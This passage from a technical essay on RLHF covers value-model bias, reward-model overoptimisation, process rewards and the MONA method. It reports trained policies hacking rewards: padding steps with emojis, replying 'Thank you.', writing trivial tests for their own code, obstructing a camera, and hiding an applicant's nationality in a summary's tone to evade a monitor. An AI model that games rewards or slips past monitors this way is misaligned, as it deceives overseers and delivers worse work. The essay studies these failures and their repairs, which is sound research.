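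$$\|b_V + b_R\|^2 = \|b_V\|^2 + \|b_R\|^2 + 2\,b_V\cdot b_R$$

Removing $b_V$ shortens the total bias vector unless $b_R$ has a component opposite to $b_V$ that is more than half as long as $b_V$. In a model with billions of parameters, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so removing the value errors should normally help. This argument fails if $b_R$ and $b_V$ are related, and there are good reasons to think they sometimes are.

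A value model that starts as a copy of the reward model may share its biases. Suppose the reward model overrates confident phrasing. When a response opens with a confident phrase, people would give the finished text 0.5 on average, and the reward model would give it 0.7. The value model might give the opening 0.8, because the phrase makes up most of the text so far. Its error of 0.1 adds to the reward model's error of 0.2, so the estimate used to train the policy is 0.3 too high. Training the value model on the reward model's scores for finished responses lowers the estimate to 0.7 but doesn't correct the reward model's error. The ByteDance failure doesn't show this overlap, because the training reward there was a fixed answer check.

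The errors can also cancel. This may have happened when Zhu and colleagues restricted their value model and their policy's replies stopped getting longer. Training the value model further would tend to undo the cancellation.

An accurate value model can help a policy learn to exploit errors in the reward model. If padded answers score well and usually start with a stock phrase, a good value model's estimate rises as soon as the phrase appears. With λ below 1, the phrase gets most of its credit at that point, with little noise from the hundreds of tokens that follow. This is how a value model is supposed to work, and it works equally well when the rewarded behavior is something people would dislike.

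### How far can a policy climb before quality falls?

The A and B example has quality falling from the first step. More often quality rises for a while, because the reward model is right about most of the responses that the policy writes at the start. Suppose a policy writes poor answers 60% of the time, good ones 39% of the time and padded ones 1% of the time. The reward model gives them 0, 1 and 1.5, and people would give them 0, 1 and 0. The best policy for each strength β of the drift penalty follows from the closed form given earlier:

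| β | Padded answers | Reward model's average | People's average | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 1.40 | 0.21 | 3.33 |

At first, most of the improvement comes from replacing poor answers with good ones. Once the poor answers are nearly gone, the only way to raise the score further is to write padded answers instead of good ones.

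Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

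With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. α sets the initial gain and β the later decline. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. With the invented values α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 0.90 when the divergence is 20, and all the gains are gone at 148. Lowering β to 0.16 moves the peak to a divergence of 70 and raises it to 1.34. Small reductions in β can therefore matter a great deal, and in the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α.

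An example from their appendix shows the process on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the winner described a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the winner was a garbled description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

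The pothole answer illustrates a limit of experiments with gold models. These experiments measure how far the proxy strays from the gold model's labels, but those labels may not match what people want either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as a separate source of overoptimisation that their setup leaves out, and mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Reward error, defined here relative to judgement on reflection, includes both gaps, but experiments with gold models can measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model.

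Later work has clarified the role of data, which the 2022 fits described less cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts to find the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the peak followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A fit to $\log M$ reached 0.990, too close to distinguish the two forms for this proxy, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better for the larger ones. A fit to $\sqrt M$ reached only 0.803.

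The theory behind the curve treats training as a search for the best item on a list. Each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in quality satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ part holds because a policy that stays near its starting point can't concentrate on very rare responses. The $M$ part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. The recommended divergence is therefore around $\log(pM)$, which grows very slowly. If gains were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise them by about 9%.

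In this deliberately crude model, a comparison gives no information about any response outside the pair, whereas a real reward model generalises from one text to another, sometimes wrongly. The model is also better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse, because the proof uses a proxy equal to the average quality given the data, and optimising that proxy never lowers expected quality. Real proxies can be confidently wrong about text unlike their training data. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy, but selected or reweighted responses from a fixed one.

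### Is a more exact optimiser safer?

The measurements give little support for the idea that training becomes safer once bootstrap bias is removed and the policy pursues only the stated reward. Best-of-n sampling uses no value model and no gradient, yet its gold scores still rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores for best-of-n and PPO, although PPO reached a somewhat higher gold score. The type of curve they used for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores, found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Since overoptimisation appears in methods that have no value model, value errors can't be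 a necessary cause of it.

A better optimiser may reach the decline in human score sooner. In the example with padded answers, a run with noisy or biased gradients might end near the row with a human score of 0.82, while the same number of steps with exact gradients might end at 0.21. A better optimiser helps until the human score peaks, then does harm unless the developer also shortens the run.

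A limit on divergence doesn't fully protect against this. Some of the changes caused by value errors may increase divergence without affecting the reward model's score or real quality. A more exact method can use all of the same divergence to raise the score. Best-of-n reached its peak at a far smaller divergence than PPO, so a limit tuned for one method could be much too loose for another.

Value errors are a poor safeguard, however, because they introduce false targets of their own and may push the policy towards the reward model's mistakes as easily as away from them. With an exact gradient, the only remaining target is the reward model's score. The case for exactness depends on developers having independent judgements to compare with that score, so that they can decide when to stop training.

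A direct test would hold the reward model fixed, vary only λ or the value model, and have people or a stronger reward model kept out of training score the resulting policies. The main experiments all fall short of this. Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ but recorded only the training reward, and when they used an outside judge, the policies they compared differed in more than λ. Gao and colleagues had a suitable gold model for scoring, but the only PPO setting they varied was the drift penalty. Zhu and colleagues changed the value model but didn't measure its value errors.

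### What the drift penalty can and can't do

The drift penalty is the usual defence against reward error. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, penalised runs had higher proxy scores at a given distance from the starting policy, but their gold scores were not measurably different. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

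Whether the penalty can work depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true quality plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while their divergence from it stays close to 0. If true quality is light-tailed, those policies are hardly better than the starting policy.

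Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy could raise the share of responses scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 1,000 and leave the rest as they were. The average score would rise by about 10 or more, while the divergence would be

$$0.001\times\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} - 0.001 \approx 0.02$$

If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50. In the heavy-tailed case, the same rise incurs almost no penalty, and 999 responses in 1,000 are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the penalty wouldn't rule out such a policy, not that ordinary training would find it.

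Researchers looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled sequences were mostly close to a normal distribution. An adversarial search against the larger model found a sequence that scored about 1.9 above average, but the language model almost never wrote it. Using it in 1% of responses would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore don't seem to have dangerous heavy-tailed errors, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

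The decline in Gao's curves still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues show that if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty makes quality grow without bound. Gao and colleagues had a similar result for normally distributed quality and noise. When the noise is independent of quality and has the same variance, half of every increase in the proxy score is real, and the gold score never falls. Both teams conclude that error and quality must be related in some other way. Gao and colleagues point to text outside the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on answers of moderate length might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

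Selecting for a learned reward can fail even if its average error is zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and is 0 for all others. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting harder for the score can't produce excellent responses.

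### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A more accurate reward model should reduce reward error, but it doesn't always train a better policy in the time available. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to reward variance, which is how widely scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write. This variance is different from noise in a gradient estimate, and more of it is useful. Benchmarks usually measure accuracy by how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

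With two equally likely responses, the gradient is a quarter of the gap between their scores, so the policy learns a hundredth as fast from a correct ranking with a gap of 0.01 as from one with a gap of 1. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with exact gradients, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time about tenfold.

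Experiments tested this idea with a gold reward model in place of human judgments, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and RLOO. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, with a variance of 0.111. Another, trained on the policy's own responses, ranked only 66% of pairs of those responses correctly but had a variance of 0.630. The perfectly accurate model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy reward model even worked better than training on the gold score itself, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

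After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be an extreme case. The finding is also about how quickly the gold score rises, so it gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate reward model for a long training run.

Low reward variance should also make bootstrapping more dangerous, though these experiments had no value model to test this. In the earlier example, the value model scored the worse of two tokens 0.02 higher, while the better token truly led by 0.1, so the real reward needed a weight above 1/6 to favor the better token. If the reward model separates the two by only 0.01, the weight must exceed 2/3. A developer who switches to a more accurate reward model whose scores vary less may therefore have to raise λ, unless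 the value errors shrink along with the differences in reward.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, propose to widen the gaps directly. Their method rescores each group of responses to make the variance as large as possible while keeping the same order, average and allowed range. Some responses get the maximum score, some get the minimum, and at most one set of adjacent responses shares a value in between. For example, if four equally likely responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, their new scores are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The gap between the middle two grows from 0.1 to 0.8. This should speed up learning if the reward model ranked those two correctly, but if it didn't, the error becomes eight times as large.

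### Repairs aimed at the reward

Raising λ, pretraining the value model and averaging several value models all address errors in the value estimates. Errors in the reward model need separate fixes, because even several value models would learn from that same model and reproduce its mistakes.

One remedy is to make the reward model pessimistic about responses it might be overrating. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this by fine-tuning an ordinary reward model. Each step uses best-of-n sampling to find the responses that currently score highest, then lowers their scores relative to those of a reference policy. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons. This should reduce high scores that rest on extrapolation while preserving those supported by the data. On the summarisation task, the method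 raised the win rate of best-of-n against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO also performed well when trained against the pessimistic model with no drift penalty, even though the policy moved far from its starting point, so a large divergence is not by itself evidence of overoptimisation.

A similarly cautious approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and use, for instance, the lowest of their scores. If three models give a response 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the policy receives 0.4, so it gains little from a quirk that only one model has. But if all three learned to favour length from the same comparisons, they may all give a padded answer 0.9, and the minimum is still 0.9. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation, but they note that this work often takes the reward model as given and leaves open how much optimisation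 the model's data can support.

Bounding the reward affects both kinds of error. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends bounded rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off, as a sigmoid curve does. The sigmoid turns scores of 2, 4 and 8 into about 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00. A policy that has reached 4 therefore gains almost nothing by finding text that scores 8, and the reward model is least reliable at extreme scores. A bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues describe.

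The value model benefits because it no longer has to predict very large numbers. Large rewards give the returns a high variance, and the paper hypothesises that this variance makes the value model's squared-error loss harder to optimise. If so, a change meant to limit reward error would also reduce value error.

Bounding the reward with a sigmoid also has drawbacks. It can't correct a wrong ranking of two responses, because it preserves their order, yet it can change which policy has the highest average reward. For example, a policy that always scores 2 has a lower average raw score than one that scores 0 or 5 with equal chance, but a higher average after the sigmoid. The sigmoid also shrinks the differences among good responses, which lowers the reward variance that learning speed depends on. GRPO partly reverses this shrinkage by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

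The most direct repair is to retrain the reward model on fresh human comparisons, and Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, four stages would raise the gold score at the old peak from 0.90 to 2.14. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that distances from successive stages add up. Gao and colleagues expect that assumption to fail when the stages become very short.

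A new reward model also creates new value errors. If it corrects the score of an overrated style of response from 0.8 to 0.5, a value model that has learned to predict 0.8 is now 0.3 too high. With λ = 1, the outdated estimates would only add noise until the value model learned the new scores. With a lower λ, they would keep reinforcing the style that the new comparisons were meant to discourage. Developers could avoid this by pausing policy training and fitting the value model to the new scores first, much as ByteDance did before it began reinforcement learning.

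## Can value estimates be used as rewards on purpose?

Two methods deliberately use estimates of future success as rewards, whereas earlier sections treated any gap between a value estimate and the eventual reward as an error. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, regardless of what happens afterwards.

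Process reward models are most common in mathematics, where a step is usually a line or a short paragraph. Some learn from people who mark steps as right or wrong. Others learn from automatic labels. To produce a label, a language model finishes the solution several times from the end of a step, and the results determine the step's score. A process reward model trained on automatic labels is close to a value model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes rule-based rewards, such as correctness checks, from rewards that a trained model computes. Process reward models are trained, so they can overrate a step just as an ordinary reward model can overrate a response.

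### Sums and differences

Suppose a process reward model puts the chance of success at 0.5 before a response begins and at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 after its three steps. The policy could receive each score as a reward, or only the change in the score. Now let the policy insert an idle step after the first one, such as a restatement of the question, which leaves the estimate at 0.7:

| Payment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Total with the idle step |
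|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Differences | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the scores themselves are used as rewards, every positive score raises the sum, so a policy can increase its total reward without limit by writing more steps. If the rewards are instead the differences between consecutive scores, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the last score minus the first, regardless of the number of steps.

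Rewarding each step with the change in score leaves the best policy unchanged if the score after the end counts as 0, by the theorem on potential-based shaping. The scores then act only as baselines and can't change the average update. To teach the policy something it can't learn from the outcome, a developer must credit each step with its own change in score and leave out later changes, which is one-step bootstrapping and brings the same bias.

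### What policies did with step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried the summed version by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO, using a verifiable reward plus the scores of a process reward model. To label each step for the process reward model's training, they had a larger model finish the solution from there eight times and marked the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This label is a poor measure of whether the step was needed. If the larger model succeeds in 30% of attempts from some point, a step there that adds nothing would still be marked correct about 94% of the time.

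The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some only a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the opening steps scored above 0.9 and the emoji step only 0.2, but even low scores were positive, so the total reached 146.42, compared with 5 for a correct answer. After one pass through the data, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. Training on the verifiable reward alone raised accuracy to 30.6%.

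Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the three example steps would receive −0.1, −0.2 and 0, and the idle step would receive −0.1. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step's score counts as 0, and that step receives only the success reward. Before the success reward is added, the example steps would receive 0.1, 0.6 and 0. Later scores cancel when the rewards are summed, so the return from each step before the last is that step's own score plus the success reward, and extra steps no longer add to the total.

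With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, 0.9 points higher than with the verifiable reward alone. The comparison doesn't include repeated runs, so this gain is uncertain. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the repaired scores improved on the verifiable reward in almost every comparison, though often only slightly. The evidence that summing is harmful is much stronger than the evidence that repaired scores help.

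In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw a policy exploit summed scores in a different way. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked each step. The model gave correct steps positive scores and incorrect steps negative scores. In a nine-step solution with a wrong answer, the policy spent three steps planning and six solving. With summed scores, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The solving steps' scores added up to -0.17, so the policy would have earned 2.71 rather than 2.54 by stopping after the plan.

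Policies learned to plan without solving the problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had a verifiable reward. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

Their alternative replaces the sum with the minimum, so the worst step determines the value of the whole response. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its score as their return, and later steps receive 0. In practice, they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight that grows as the score falls:

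$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

As $T$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the worst step. They used $T = 0.1$, which would give the three-step example a total of 0.64, close to its minimum of 0.6. In the nine-step solution, every step now had a negative return, and the first incorrect step had the lowest, −0.32.

The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, in per cent, for three starting models. All the process rewards here use the minimum:

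| Reward | 7B general model | 7B mathematics model | 1.5B mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Learned process reward | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Verifiable reward | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Process reward, plus a verifiable reward on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the accuracy of the verifiable reward. The score of 53.3 is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over the verifiable reward come from one test of 40 problems, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5% with process rewards and 60% with the verifiable reward. Each figure also comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate.

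That choice matters most for the runs that used only the learned reward, because they later failed. At around step 270, the process reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored these phrases highly regardless of whether a solution followed. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a single well-scored step is as good as a full solution.

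Cheng, Qiao and colleagues saw this failure in every experiment that used only the learned reward. In their main runs, having answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems was enough to prevent it. When they doubled the process rewards in another run, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer check accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

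### Measuring progress with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, credit each step with its own difference and accept the bias. They measure the difference under a separate policy μ, called the prover. A step's progress is the prover's chance of finishing the problem correctly after the step minus its chance before. Apart from a baseline, the policy learns from

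$$A^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

where the first term comes from a verifiable reward and the second from a network trained to predict the prover's success. (This α is unrelated to the one that sets λ by length.)

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they were the same, the sum would be $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. The prover also shouldn't be too capable, because if it can solve the problem from anywhere, its chance of success is the same after every step. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps any correct answer succeeds 34% and 76% of the time, so the gap grows from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, it succeeds 97% and almost 100% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points.

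For a small update at a single point in the response, the improvement in the true success rate is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(A^\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[A^\pi A^\mu]$$

with both terms taken over the policy's own choices. The prover therefore helps if it tends to prefer the same steps as the true advantage, and it helps more if its preferences are strong. Setlur and colleagues state a more generous result, in which variation in the prover's scores helps in its own right. Their 2024 proof appears to reverse the sign of a difference between the new and old policies, however. Variation can't be enough by itself, since a prover with a strong preference for the wrong step has plenty of it.

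They trained policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. Adding the progress reward to the verifiable reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 points for both sizes, and the policies needed only about a sixth of the samples to match the accuracy reached with the verifiable reward alone. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although both soon outperformed it.

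The values of α that worked best in validation were high, at 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, where A's true lead is 0.1, a prover that rated B just over 0.02 higher than A would reverse the update at α = 5. The gains suggest that the prover's errors seldom reversed updates, or that the extra signal outweighed them. On a hard problem, nearly every attempt fails, so the verifiable reward is almost always 0. The progress reward still separates good steps from bad ones within those failed attempts. The trained policies also solved problems that the starting policy had missed in 256 attempts.

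Training failed when the researchers rewarded the prover's chance of success after each step instead of the change in that chance. The policy opened every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and didn't improve from there. In one answer, it then counted 104,005 ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, when there are 12,650. Restating a problem doesn't change the prover's chance of success, so it earns no reward for progress, but it earns a high reward for the chance itself if the prover was already likely to succeed. The progress reward subtracts the chance of success before the step, which acts as a baseline. Subtracting it wouldn't change the update if the update were averaged exactly over every possible step. With a limited number of samples, leaving it out made the updates so noisy that the policy got stuck restating problems.

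### Training each step on a forecast

Both Gao, Xu and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues derive process rewards from predictions of whether an answer will be correct, so any weaknesses in the check for correctness also affect the rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses estimates for the opposite purpose, to keep later outcomes from influencing earlier steps.

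Their concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns an undeserved return through at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. A policy that writes tests for its own code, for example, might write trivial tests first and then careless code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the reward for the code. MONA trains the step on

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

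where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the step leads to. Under MONA, the policy gains nothing at the current step from making a later reward easier to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an idealised agent, which has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any future ones.

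The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the code. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage, and the code's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and a higher training reward, but the code did badly on high-quality hidden tests. MONA earned less training reward but produced code that did better on the hidden tests. Each method had ten runs.

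In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second language model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the policy learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressed doubts about an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor almost never flagged these summaries, yet changing only the nationality greatly reduced the policy's score. The policy trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. Each method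 had five runs.

The third environment was a small grid in which the policy earned a hand-coded reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it saw a block go in. The policy from ordinary training used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The policy trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

### Forecasts and value models

One-step bootstrapping also replaces later rewards with an estimate, but it would not have prevented these exploits. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness. Code written afterwards passes all of the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. The first step then receives

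| Training signal for the tests | Trivial | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo return, on average | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| One-step bootstrapping with an exact value model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| MONA with no forecast | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MONA with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

An accurate value model credits the first step of an exploit for the rewards that come later, as it does with the stock phrase that opens padded answers. An overseer who never sees those rewards won't necessarily give the first step that credit.

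As an estimate of the training reward, the overseer's forecast of 0.4 for trivial tests is poor, because the code will earn 1. Let $F$ be the forecast after a step, with $V^\pi$ and $H^\pi$ again the expected training reward and the expected human score. The forecast's value error is then

$$F - V^\pi = (F - H^\pi) - (V^\pi - H^\pi)$$

The last bracket is the expected reward error. Its minus sign cancels the reward error that training on $V^\pi$ would introduce, leaving only the overseer's own error, $F - H^\pi$. If people would give the finished code 0.3 after trivial tests and 0.6 after thorough ones, the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5 are each off by 0.1. The value errors in earlier examples cancelled a reward error by luck, but MONA makes the cancellation systematic, provided that the overseer's errors differ less between the available steps than the reward's errors do.

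An experiment with the loan task supports the distinction. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval with the result a frozen model got by finishing each episode. Training was still myopic, but the forecast now depended on outcomes, and the policy again hid nationality in its summaries because the frozen model responded to their tone. An estimate based on outcomes can restore the exploit even when the policy being trained no longer controls the later steps. A prover like the one in *Rewarding Progress* would carry the same risk wherever the final check can be exploited.

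### What the overseer has to get right

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming task, the policy could still write code that recognises each expected test and returns a stored answer. The "Thank you." replies are another example, since a single reply earned a high score. Developers therefore need to keep steps short enough for the overseer to judge. The policy also has an incentive to make its current step look more useful than it is, so it can exploit approval like any other learned score.

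The agent also loses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Leading players thought it was a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Giving up such moves has no benefit in Go, because the reward there is exactly right.

Their experiments give little evidence about the size of this drawback for language models. Both language tasks had only two steps, and MONA did well with almost no forecast of later results. In the grid, the forecast was initially perfect, because the researchers computed it from the value function of a policy that already behaved as they wanted. They then added noise to the forecast and trained the agent to look several steps ahead before relying on it. This has the same form as the k-step estimates used in bootstrapping, with the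 overseer's forecast in place of the value model. With noisier forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, but when it looked far enough ahead, it blocked the camera again. Even with heavy noise, the agent solved the task without the exploit at some intermediate distances.

An overseer can gain foresight by consulting others, at some risk. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a prediction market forecast the value of each step. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the forecast, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the exploit. Asking overseers how they would finish the task themselves is safer, but it limits the policy to plans they could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a compromise in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the policy carries on, without watching what it does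 next.

The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, where it says developers should be able to detect and correct most reward hacking. It also acknowledges Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that myopic training may not produce a myopic policy, because a model can learn to pursue longer-term goals even if training doesn't reward them. Withholding outcomes also makes some exploits harder for the overseer to catch. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing overseers simulated consequences before they judge a response, so that they are less likely to reward flattery. Flattery can succeed in a single step, so MONA can't remove it. Simulated outcomes might expose it, but they could also bring back the multi-step exploits that MONA prevents.
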